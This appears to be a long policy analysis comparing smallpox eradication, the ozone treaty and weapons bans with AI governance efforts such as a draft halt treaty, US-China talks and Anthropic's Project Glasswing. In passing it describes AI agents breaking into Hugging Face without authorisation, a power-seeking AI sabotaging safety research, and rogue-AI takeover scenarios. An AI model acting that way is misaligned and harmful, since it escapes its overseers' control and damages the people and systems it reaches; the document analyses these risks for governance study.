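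If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. A state that used force would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and stop once the danger had passed. It could not use the attack to take territory or change a government.

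Yudkowsky asked Critch in 2022 what violence his plan would use against countries that refused, and this draft gives a direct answer. The threat is believable against a small country but much less so against the United States or China, since an attack on either could start a nuclear war. The treaty can therefore work only if both governments want it to.

A member could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. The paper acknowledges that such rules are difficult to enforce. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The paper mentions one stronger option, left out of the draft agreement, in which American and Chinese officials would install switches that let each side permanently disable the other's chips.

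### How the draft answers the six questions

| Question | What the draft provides | How complete it is |
|---|---|---|
| End state | No new models above 10²⁴ FLOP; chips and research under supervision | Clear about the halt, vague about what follows |
| Actors | The United States and China in charge, other countries as members, a technical body for inspections | Complete |
| Order of steps | Six stages, from a joint declaration to safe superintelligence | Clear order, but no dates for reaching agreement |
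| Trigger | Numerical limits for training; "credible evidence" for the use of force | No standard of proof or acceptable rate of false alarms |
| Refusers | Loss of chips, then sanctions, then sabotage or military attack | Complete |
| Exit condition | Proof that alignment methods work, among other conditions | Outlined, but the two governments in charge decide |

The lack of a standard of proof is dangerous. Suppose satellites detect an unexplained rise in electricity use at a factory, and a thousand chips could finish a banned training run in 12 days. A government might feel it had to attack before anyone could check the site. The executive council would review the attack, but perhaps only afterwards.

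The treaty has no end date, and the conditions for ending the halt appear only in the accompanying report. They include years of success in solving alignment problems, expert agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under worldwide supervision. Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. These aims are sensible, but none has a measurable test, so the United States or China could prolong the halt for its own reasons.

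### What a halt would cost

The paper accepts that an authoritarian government could misuse a system that tracks chips and researchers, but argues that the alternative is worse, because a private company could build superintelligence first and leave one to ten people in control of it. This is a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it doesn't make the executive council safe. The draft would allow chips with a remote switch that the council could use if it could not verify compliance, so two governments might gain power over everyone else's most advanced computers. Carlsmith's worry about international restraint fully applies here.

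A halt would also delay whatever good superintelligence might do. Scher and colleagues reply that people would keep today's AI and could still develop specialised tools. They argue that a 10% chance of human extinction, a figure they say many experts accept, would be intolerable in any other field. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes further and calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

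The number of lives lost to a halt depends heavily on how long it lasts. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 million lives. If superintelligence would otherwise save 20 million lives a year, an invented figure, a 40-year halt would lose as many. If the chance were 1%, a halt of more than four years would lose more lives than it saved, leaving out future generations. The case for a long halt is stronger if extinction is more likely or if future generations count, and weaker if the halt removes only part of the risk.

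Some people think a short pause would be enough, because AI could soon take over the research needed to make AI safe. The paper argues that early systems may not be good enough at this research, while more capable ones may not be trustworthy. It says a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but advises against depending on it.

The most obvious objection is that no government capable of leading the halt is willing to lead it. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not exist, but expect leaders to act once they understand the danger. Abecassis, a co-author, compares the treaty to a military alliance between former enemies who face an urgent common threat. Members of past alliances of this kind could usually see the threat coming, whereas the leaders of the United States and China would have to act on a danger that many experts still dispute. MIRI reports in *A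 Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that members of both houses of Congress have asked it for concrete proposals, which shows some interest but not support.

### How far the United States and China have got

The American and Chinese governments have been talking about AI since May 2024, when officials first met in Geneva. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks the previous November. China used the Geneva meeting partly to object to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

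When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed to start a new dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both. The Greek website InfoCom noted that the White House announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover, or what information the two sides would share.

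Neither government can warn the other about an incident that a company has kept secret. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each country would first need to make its large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He suggests one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country.

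Before the leaders met again in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set out his aims for the dialogue. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists them as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and setting up the incident channel. None of these aims would limit what either country may build.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was almost entirely positive but that its dangers called for care. He said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation and would not allow measures that stifled the technology, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping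 aos EUA* reports.

The main result Bessent announced was an agreement between the United States and China that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. He said this would not affect the two countries' competition. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he calls America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is a direct argument against slowing down.

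China's public position is more open to common rules. In October its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). But he called for joint work on developing AI as well as governing it, and neither he nor Xi proposed a slowdown. A country that is behind has a reason to want rules for the leader, so these statements are weak evidence that China would accept limits on its own companies.

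The draft's six stages can be used to judge roughly how far the talks have come. The first stage includes a joint declaration by the two leaders ruling out certain uses of AI, which the agreement on military decisions partly fulfils. The incident channel resembles one item in the second stage, under which each country would also report its most important AI systems to the other every year and give notice before large training runs. The third stage includes limits on training and tests of the methods for verifying them, and the two governments have not begun to discuss it publicly.

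Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He told a panel that the United States is ahead in AI, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That gives each government a reason to continue development, which the draft treaty requires both to stop.

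## Using AI to strengthen defences and institutions

A slowdown or halt would only give researchers and governments more time, which they would still have to use to make AI safe. Carlsmith thinks AI should do much of this work during the "sweet spot" he describes in *AI for AI safety*, before systems can disempower humanity. If he is right, AI could speed up the collective response as well as the arrival of the danger.

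### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the first, AI systems help build more capable systems, which help build the next ones. In the second, systems that people can already use safely help improve research and oversight, so that people can safely use more capable ones. The second loop has to outpace the first or restrain it.

How much AI speeds up a kind of work depends on how much of it people still have to do. Suppose AI does its share of any project ten times as fast as people would. If people have to do only a tenth of the work of building better AI, that work goes about five times as fast. If they have to do half of the work in safety research, because somebody must check the results, it goes less than twice as fast. Safety research then falls further behind the longer this continues.

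Carlsmith hopes for what he calls a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", meaning a large number of improvements by many people and AI systems, none of them decisive alone. This is very close to Critch's pivotal process, with AI doing much of the work.

The argument also affects when to slow down. If the world can manage only limited restraint, Carlsmith would rather use it during the sweet spot, when AI can make the extra time productive. But he admits that early restraint might make later restraint easier by giving governments and companies practice. He also thinks people are right to distrust a plan to race ahead and slow down only at the last moment.

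One careful company cannot carry out this strategy alone, because its safety research helps only if careless companies adopt the results.

### Can AI do the safety research?

Carlsmith considers automated alignment research the most important use of AI for safety. AI systems already grade other systems' outputs during training and watch their written reasoning for signs of cheating. Later systems might propose new ideas, criticise them and run the experiments.

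He takes three objections most seriously. People may be unable to tell good safety research from research that only looks good. A power-seeking AI may sabotage safety research while doing its other work properly. And any system capable enough to help may already be capable enough to take over. The first two problems make each other worse, since sabotage is easier when nobody can evaluate the work. They also affect safety research more than capability research, where it is usually clear whether a new training method raises a model's scores.

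Some people conclude that humans must solve alignment before AI can help. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues (2024), who argue that plans to use AI for alignment assume that somebody has solved the problem along the way. As of early 2024, MIRI's leaders wanted to go further and make humans more intelligent before trying to solve alignment.

Carlsmith thinks it would be "extremely foolish" to give up on AI's help before seriously trying to use it. That is reasonable as long as trying doesn't become an excuse for building more dangerous systems, a risk he mentions in a footnote. He also worries that AI will automate capability research well before it can do much for safety, or that companies will not invest enough in safety work.

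METR's November study of Anthropic suggests that the first loop is already running. Anthropic's 14-day rule slightly favours the second loop because it exempts safety research.

### Forecasts, negotiations and inspections

AI could also help the institutions that would have to agree on restraint. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends developing tools that help people anticipate new dangers and tools that help rival groups work together.

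AI is well suited to forecasting because developers can train a system by comparing its predictions with what happened. A system with a long record of accurate predictions about wars and elections might persuade a sceptical government to take a warning about AI seriously. But nobody could check how well it predicts AI catastrophes, because none has happened yet.

Forethought also suggests that automated negotiation could help laboratories and countries find agreements that benefit both sides. In the talks on biological weapons, an AI system might have helped by comparing hundreds of alternative wordings overnight, but it could not have made Russia, Iran or the United States want inspections.

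Verification may be the most useful application. Drug companies and AI developers resist inspectors because inspectors would learn their secrets. An AI inspector could read a company's training records, answer one agreed question, such as whether a training run exceeded a legal limit, and then be deleted. Carlsmith lists such privacy-preserving inspection among the things AI might make possible. Both sides would need to be sure that nobody had tampered with the inspector, which is also a difficult verification problem.

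### Giving defenders the first access

Cybersecurity is the best test so far of whether AI can strengthen defences in time. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and, through *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave access to companies and nonprofits that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

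The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of its models and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. (Open-source software is code that anyone can read and reuse, and volunteers maintain much of it.)

The model's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

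In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project. They came from more than 15 countries, and many work in power, water and healthcare. In October, Anthropic merged the project into a programme with three levels of access. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the least restricted level is for a small group authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight control, and Anthropic and the US government vet each member together. OpenAI has also restricted access to its Astra model.

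### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found about 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of the total were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that these figures come from only 33 organisations, which had released over 9,300 patches, or about one for every 14 flaws. Anthropic expects the true number of flaws to be at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check most of these claims because partners don't publish unfixed flaws.

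The open-source work is easier to follow. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of what its models have found and what has happened since. By 2 November the models had produced 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94% of them real. The dashboard's May figures, which Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied to a security mailing list, allow a comparison:

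| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The backlog tripled even though the share of flaws that were patched doubled. Maintainers fixed 532 flaws in just over five months. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports, even if no new ones arrived. Some of the reports are probably false alarms, and Anthropic may have missed some patches, so the true backlog is likely to be smaller.

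Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, gives a harsher verdict. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, a list of individual findings that accompanies the dashboard. Of the genuine, distinct flaws in the ledger, 4% were marked as fixed. The share of all possible flaws is lower, at about 0.6%, but that figure is unfair to the project because nobody had yet reviewed or reported most of them.

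The gap between 217 and the dashboard's 629 is harder to excuse. VulnCheck had found a similar mismatch in September, when the ledger listed 202 fixes and the dashboard listed 421.

False alarms also take up maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He examined 34 and found that 19 were not security flaws. Results from one project can't disprove Anthropic's 94% figure, especially since many reports go to maintainers without outside review. The 94% also includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so it overstates how useful the reports are.

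Organisations that fix their own code have done much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that business customers used a weaker, publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source volunteers, by contrast, were so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

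Money for maintainers would help. According to the Atlantic Council, the Linux Foundation announced in March $12.5 million in grants from AI and software companies to help maintainers handle the reports. In October, Anthropic released a scanner that lets maintainers request checks of their own code, though they have to sort the results themselves.

### How long the head start lasts

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. If so, defenders would have a head start of roughly 8 to 14 months from April, far less than the four years open-source maintainers would need at their current pace.

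Attackers are already using AI models less capable than the best ones. In May, the security firm Sysdig saw intruders use an AI agent after breaking in through a flaw in a programming tool, according to the data company HaystackID. But there is no sign so far of a general collapse in security. The podcast Open Source Security (2026) discussed VulnCheck's finding that the number of published flaws rose sharply in the first half of 2026 while the number that attackers exploited did not grow. This is mildly reassuring, but the period ended less than three months after Glasswing began, when few people outside Glasswing had access to Mythos Preview.

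Some institutions may respond badly to the threat. In May, NHS England reportedly ordered staff to remove several hundred code repositories from public view because AI had made it easier to find flaws. Kimmich and John (2026) object in *Open by Default After AI* that the order contradicted British government policy and that there was no evidence it had hindered attackers.

### Byrnes's case against relying on defence

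Steven Byrnes (2022) argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that even very powerful good AI might fail to protect the world from bad AI. Attack may be easier than defence. People may also not trust a defensive AI enough to let it act, and its owners, unlike a rogue system, have to obey laws, keep political support and pay for the work.

Glasswing offers some support for this. Anthropic has to verify its findings, protect them from leaks and wait for volunteers to write patches, and users remain exposed until they install them. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw and doesn't have to wait for permission. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July acted without authorisation.

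But 2026 is only a partial test. Many of the delays come from a shortage of reviewers and programmers, which money and better AI can reduce. Mozilla's experience suggests that a well-staffed organisation can keep up. Today's attackers are also far weaker than the AGI that Byrnes had in mind, and software is only one possible target. Patching software would not stop a rogue AI from helping someone make a biological weapon, though Carlsmith thinks AI could also speed up the development of vaccines, rapid tests and disease surveillance.

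Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. He thought the only workable answers might be extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, creating friendly AGIs that no longer accept human correction, or building an enormous defence system. Any of these could be a pivotal act if one actor did it alone.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives a reason to expect defenders to face weaker rogue AIs at first. A rogue AI whose developer will soon replace it may attack early despite having little chance of success, because waiting means certain defeat. Defenders could learn from these early attacks, provided they are too weak to cause irreversible harm.

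Defence also has an advantage over restraint, because defenders don't have to solve a stag hunt before they start. A software patch protects the organisation that installs it even if its neighbours do nothing, much as the smallpox vaccine protected a country. But patching only manages the threat, because new software brings new flaws and stronger models find old ones that earlier models missed. Carlsmith mentions that AI might end at least this part of the threat by helping programmers prove mathematically that enough of the world's code is secure, which could leave few flaws to find.

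### Depending on systems that people can't check

Carlsmith also warns of "harmful delegation". Relying on AI systems for safety could weaken people's own understanding and control, even if the systems do roughly what people intend. The same problem appears on a small scale in Glasswing, where Claude finds the flaws, makes the first estimate of their severity and searches for patches that maintainers have not announced. Stenberg used Anthropic's scanner, along with other tools, to examine Anthropic's reports. A systematic blind spot in Claude could affect several of these steps at once.

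Anthropic has added some outside checks. Six security firms reproduce many of the findings before maintainers see them. Anthropic also publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the details, for each finding in its ledger. When it later releases those details, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that they have not changed. But the hashes cannot show that a flaw was real or reveal flaws that the model failed to report.

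Defenders also depend on continued access to AI systems. A private company, with help from the US government, decides which banks, hospitals and power companies get the strongest protection. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two newer models, and foreign organisations have no vote on such decisions. A hospital that had dismissed its security staff because an AI system did their work could lose that protection within a day.

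## What the cases show about speed, coverage and failure

Smallpox is the only threat in these cases that collective action has clearly ended, and doing so took 19 years. Collective action has also nearly ended CFC production. The AI efforts are much more recent, and no measure in force limits how capable an AI system may become.

The times in the table start from an early warning or proposal. For smallpox, this is the Soviet proposal of 1958; for CFCs, the first paper on their effect on ozone, in 1974; for biological and chemical weapons, Britain's proposal of about 1968 to deal with biological weapons separately; and for AI, the essays Yudkowsky and Critch published in June 2022. These starting points are partly arbitrary. For example, governments had already agreed in 1925 not to use either kind of weapon in war, so the weapons rows cover only the bans on possessing them.

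| Case | First binding limit | Near-full coverage | Inspection | Penalty for outsiders | Substitute | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI immune system | None | None | Unspecified detectors | Disabled electronics | None | Nobody tried it |
| Smallpox eradication | None; intensified campaign after 9 years | 19 years | Visiting commissions | None | Not needed | Threat ended |
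| Ozone treaty | 13 years | 18 years for China and India, 35 for all states | National reports and air monitoring | Trade ban | Yes, once limits created a market | Nearly all production ended |
| Biological weapons ban | About 7 years | Never, while the Soviet programme ran | None | None | Other weapons | Largest programme grew in secret |
| Chemical weapons ban | About 29 years | About 45 years, on paper | Permanent inspectorate | Some trade limits | Other weapons | Declared stocks destroyed, others hidden |
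| Company safety policies | None | Not reached | A few outside evaluators | None | None | Widely copied, then loosened |
| Frontier AI laws | 3 years, for safety duties only | Not reached | Some official powers, few audits | Loss of the European market | None | No limit on capability |
| Chip controls | 4 months | Not attempted | Customs checks, some tracking | Outsiders are the target | Weaker Chinese chips | China slowed, American developers free |
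| Pacing | None | Not reached | Evaluators at two companies | None | None | One company waits 14 days |
| Verified halt | None | Not reached | Detailed in a draft | Loss of chips, then force | Existing AI only | Draft treaty |
| AI for defence | None intended | Not reached | Outside review of some findings | None | Not needed | Finds flaws faster than people fix them |

None of the features compared here separates the successes from the failures on its own. The smallpox campaign had no penalties for outsiders, while the ozone treaty relied on them. In both cases, cooperation cost governments little compared with what they gained. This may help explain their success, but a handful of famous cases can't show which feature mattered most.

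### How long binding rules take

Governments moved quickly on the ozone treaty after an alarming observation, though the process looks slow when counted from the first warning. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after Farman reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985. They could build on the Vienna Convention, which already obliged them to cooperate in developing "agreed measures, procedures and standards", as the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* explains.

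If governments responded to the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 as quickly as they did to the ozone hole, they would sign an agreement to limit AI in November 2028. However, they have no AI equivalent of the Vienna Convention. The new dialogue between the United States and China comes closest, but neither government has promised to use it to develop limits. Repeating the full ozone timetable, starting in 2022, would produce the first international limit in 2035, bring in the last of the large countries around 2040 and reach every state in 2057.

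Some AI measures have been much faster, but they bind few parties or require little of them. The United States could impose chip controls in 2022 because it did not need China's consent. Six companies signed the White House accord 17 days after Amodei's September essay, but it doesn't limit how fast they may advance.

### How fast AI is advancing

METR tracks AI progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. By May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

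METR's January estimate of the doubling time was 89 days for the period since 2024, compared with about seven months for 2019–2025. Later estimates by Anthropic and by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, are about four months.

The difference in doubling time matters a great deal over the length of a negotiation. Suppose the time horizon starts at 16 hours and governments take two years to agree. Doubling every seven months would take it to about 170 hours, or a month of full-time work, while doubling every four months would take it to about 1,000 hours, or six months of work. If negotiators set a limit to suit the slower rate and the faster one held, they would be regulating the wrong systems.

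We can't tell from either figure when AI will become dangerous. METR's tasks mostly involve software and have clear measures of success, and a model that succeeds half the time may still be useless for work that nobody can check. The trend could also slow if money, electricity or chips run short.

Forecasts of more general abilities vary even more. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reported that the median expert surveyed expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, provided it arrives this century. The institute uses a demanding definition, and has said that recent test results suggest its median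 expert substantially underestimates progress.

None of these is a forecast of catastrophe, but a first binding limit in 2035 would come too late if the Metaculus forecasters are right, and 15 years early if the median expert is right. A government that can't tell which is right has reason to prepare for the earlier date, because it can relax an unnecessary limit but may be unable to impose one after losing control.

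### What a delay costs

A simple formula shows how yearly risks accumulate:

chance of catastrophe = 1 − exp(−sum of yearly risks)

exp(−sum) is the chance of surviving all of the years. The risks below are invented numbers that illustrate how delay works, not estimates of the danger from AI.

| Yearly risk | Sum over 30 years | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 3% | 0.90 | 59% |
| Starts at 3% and halves every two years | 0.087 | 8% |
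| Stays at 3% for five years, then halves every two years | 0.237 | 21% |
| Halves every two years for six years, then returns to 3% | 0.796 | 55% |

If the annual risk starts at 0.03 and falls smoothly, halving every two years, the total risk from then on is 0.03 × 2 ÷ ln 2, or about 0.087. That is less than three years of risk at the starting level. A five-year delay before the decline begins adds 0.15, which is more than all the years after it combined.

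In the last row, the risk has fallen to an eighth of its original level after six years, but the safeguards then collapse. The chance of catastrophe over 30 years is almost as high as if nobody had acted.

The same formula shows how managing a threat differs from ending it. If a process holds the risk at 0.3% a year indefinitely, the chance of catastrophe over 30 years is about 9%, nearly as low as in the second row. But that chance rises to 26% over a century and 59% over three centuries, while in the second row it never exceeds about 8%.

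The formula makes delay look dangerous because it assumes that the risk is already at its peak. If today's systems are too weak to cause an irreversible catastrophe, a year's delay now adds very little risk, and governments might use the year to write better rules. Carlsmith's argument for saving restraint until AI can help with safety research relies on this. But the world then has to recognise when the risk begins to rise, and by the same formula, recognising it a few years late adds substantial risk.

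### What one outsider costs

Suppose that ten developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 10% a year. An agreement binds nine of them and cuts their risk to 0.1% each. The nine now contribute 0.9% and the outsider still contributes 1%, so the total falls to about 1.9%. More than half of the remaining risk comes from the one developer outside the agreement.

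Stricter rules for the nine would not help much. Even if the nine became perfectly safe, the total would fall only to 1%. Persuading the outsider to accept the existing rules would also lower it to 1%.

The outsider may also become more dangerous. If customers and staff leave the nine for a developer with fewer restrictions, and this doubles its risk, the total risk is 2.9%. If the techniques spread, as Yudkowsky expects, and there are soon five outsiders instead of one, the total is 5.9%. But an outsider that trails far behind the leaders may pose almost no risk for years. Coverage therefore has to depend on how capable the developers are, and a simple count of countries or companies can mislead. For example, the biological weapons ban had dozens of members but was still undermined by one that cheated.

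### Whether treaties achieve their aims

Governments usually try to bring in outsiders through a treaty, and the broadest study of whether treaties work is discouraging. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, gathered 224 quantitative studies of treaties between more than two countries and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Because the studies measured different things, such as trade and torture, the researchers converted each result to a common statistical scale.

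Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The researchers found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping or security. A few treaties seem to have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

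Outside trade and finance, the only design feature associated with better results was enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This is evidence against relying mainly on audits and published reports to govern AI. The finding also fits what happened in Syria, where inspectors exposed chemical weapons violations but could not punish them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from security agreements, points out that the world's nuclear and chemical inspectorates can only refer violations to the UN Security Council, where politics can block a response.

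There are good reasons not to take the result as a verdict on every treaty:

- *Averages hide exceptions.* The Montreal Protocol is an environmental treaty, and it worked. It also restricted trade and had penalties, so its success agrees with the finding about enforcement.
- *Monitors may become stricter.* Fariss's *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017) argues that human rights monitors have raised their standards over time. Their reports can therefore make a country look no better, or even worse, when its conduct has improved. Adjusting for this reveals a positive link between joining human rights treaties and respecting rights.
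- *Members differ from non-members.* A state that doesn't want nuclear weapons is more likely to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a simple comparison gives the treaty too much credit. A state may also join because its neighbours are dangerous, which biases the comparison the other way. Studies of that treaty have reached conflicting results, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* questions whether statistics can settle the matter at all.

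The first limits what anyone can infer from the study, while the other two are problems with the evidence available to it. Neither Fariss nor CSIS was replying to Hoffman. The nuclear treaty's record is also hard to dismiss. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, and that only North Korea has withdrawn.

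Treaties negotiated in smaller groups also tended to do better, perhaps because negotiators weaken the text to satisfy each additional country. Studies found larger effects when they measured from signature rather than from ratification or entry into force. In *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, a summary published by Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman attributes this to socialization, meaning that governments adopt a norm while negotiating it. If he is right, AI talks between the United States and China might influence conduct before any treaty takes effect. But a norm can fade, and the evidence for this mechanism is indirect.

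### How capture works

Regulated companies usually know more about the technology than their regulator does, and they have more money and stronger reasons to care about each clause. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how these advantages could lead American AI policy to serve companies at the public's expense. The experts worried mostly about getting no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasises some goals over others.

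They mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about, more often than lobbying. Fifteen of the 17 described it, while thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. Someone who looks for capture only in the amendments to a bill will miss much of it. A regulator might, in good faith, write strict rules about the risks that companies chose to publish and never learn about the others.

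In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for capture in news coverage of major international AI events. They identified 27 patterns, and the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares the companies' methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. Press reports and interviews can show that companies tried to influence policy, but they are weaker evidence of what the policy would otherwise have been. Identifying capture in a particular law still requires comparing its drafts and asking whether each change benefited the public.

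By that test, New York's tenfold cut in fines is the clearest case among the AI laws. The 2025 attempt to ban state rules without replacing them was potentially the most serious. OpenAI's control over what its assessors investigate is a milder version of the same problem, and the planned industry standards body could develop the same problem.

The best-known safeguard is to give the regulator its own experts and money. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding, more expertise in government and civil society, and stronger rules on transparency and ethics. These measures would help, but only companies have the most advanced models, and they can pay far more than a government for people who understand them. Excluding industry experts altogether would be a mistake. Industry engineers were useful to the ozone treaty's technical panel, but their firms could profit from the replacement chemicals.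 An AI company has no comparable product to sell if regulators tell it to stop.

### How fragmentation works

Capture requires somebody who benefits from weak rules and works to get them, but fragmentation can do as much damage without anyone intending it. Critch described this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), a year before he named the pivotal process.

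In his main story, nearly all companies adopt software that automates management, because those without it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other, faster than officials can follow. Some countries relax their rules to attract these companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries must then loosen their rules or lose influence. The companies produce cheap goods for everyone, but the software's real objectives are not quite what people want. By the time people understand this, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and other things that humans need to survive.

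Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and then with banks that automate themselves instead of losing their business, but the ending stays the same. He calls such a pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process" because it tends towards the same result whichever actors carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member to stay behind.

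This scenario is not evidence. Its ending depends on both competition and software whose objectives nobody fully understands, so better alignment might prevent it. Critch accepts this and regards safer systems and weaker competitive pressure as complementary, and arguably both necessary. The scenario still illustrates why correcting one company may achieve little. If Anthropic closed, its customers would move to a rival, and the pressure to automate AI research would remain.

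A successful pivotal process is equally robust but leads to a better result. The smallpox campaign, for example, survived the disease's return to Bangladesh. The pacing effort of 2026 is far more fragile, because a single decision by Anthropic could end nearly all of the actual delay.

Fragmentation weakened many of the other efforts too. The malaria campaign left out most of Africa, and polio survives where vaccinators can't work freely. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons but ignored it. In AI, American chip controls don't restrain American developers, and Meta rejects industry-wide coordination on standards. The European Union and the American states have different rules for the same models.

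The best safeguard so far comes from the ozone treaty, which delayed its obligations until enough countries had joined and then restricted trade with the rest. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also predicts that an agreement between leading AI states such as the United States and China would give others a strong incentive to sign. Starting with two countries fits the finding that smaller groups negotiate more effective treaties. But it gives those two a great deal of power over countries that join later, and trade restrictions are too weak to make either of them join if it refuses.

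### How erosion works

Even a process with strong rules and full coverage can weaken over time. A safety rule has visible costs every year, such as delayed products and lost sales, while its benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen. The longer the rule works, the easier it becomes to argue that nobody needs it. Competition makes this worse, because each participant can point to another that is doing less.

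Company safety policies show this erosion most clearly, since Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone and OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if rivals had lower standards. The US government weakened chip controls in exchange for minerals and sales. Treaties have eroded too. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2024) describes nuclear arms control as "in disarray" after the collapse of key treaties, although nuclear weapons are no less destructive than when governments signed those treaties.

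Turning a promise into law makes it harder to abandon, though a legislature can still repeal the law. With an automatic schedule, the rule takes effect unless someone acts to stop it. The ozone treaty did both, and expert reports gave its members regular occasions to tighten the limits. None of this guarantees that members will keep paying for the treaty, and in 2026 they agreed to a smaller fund.

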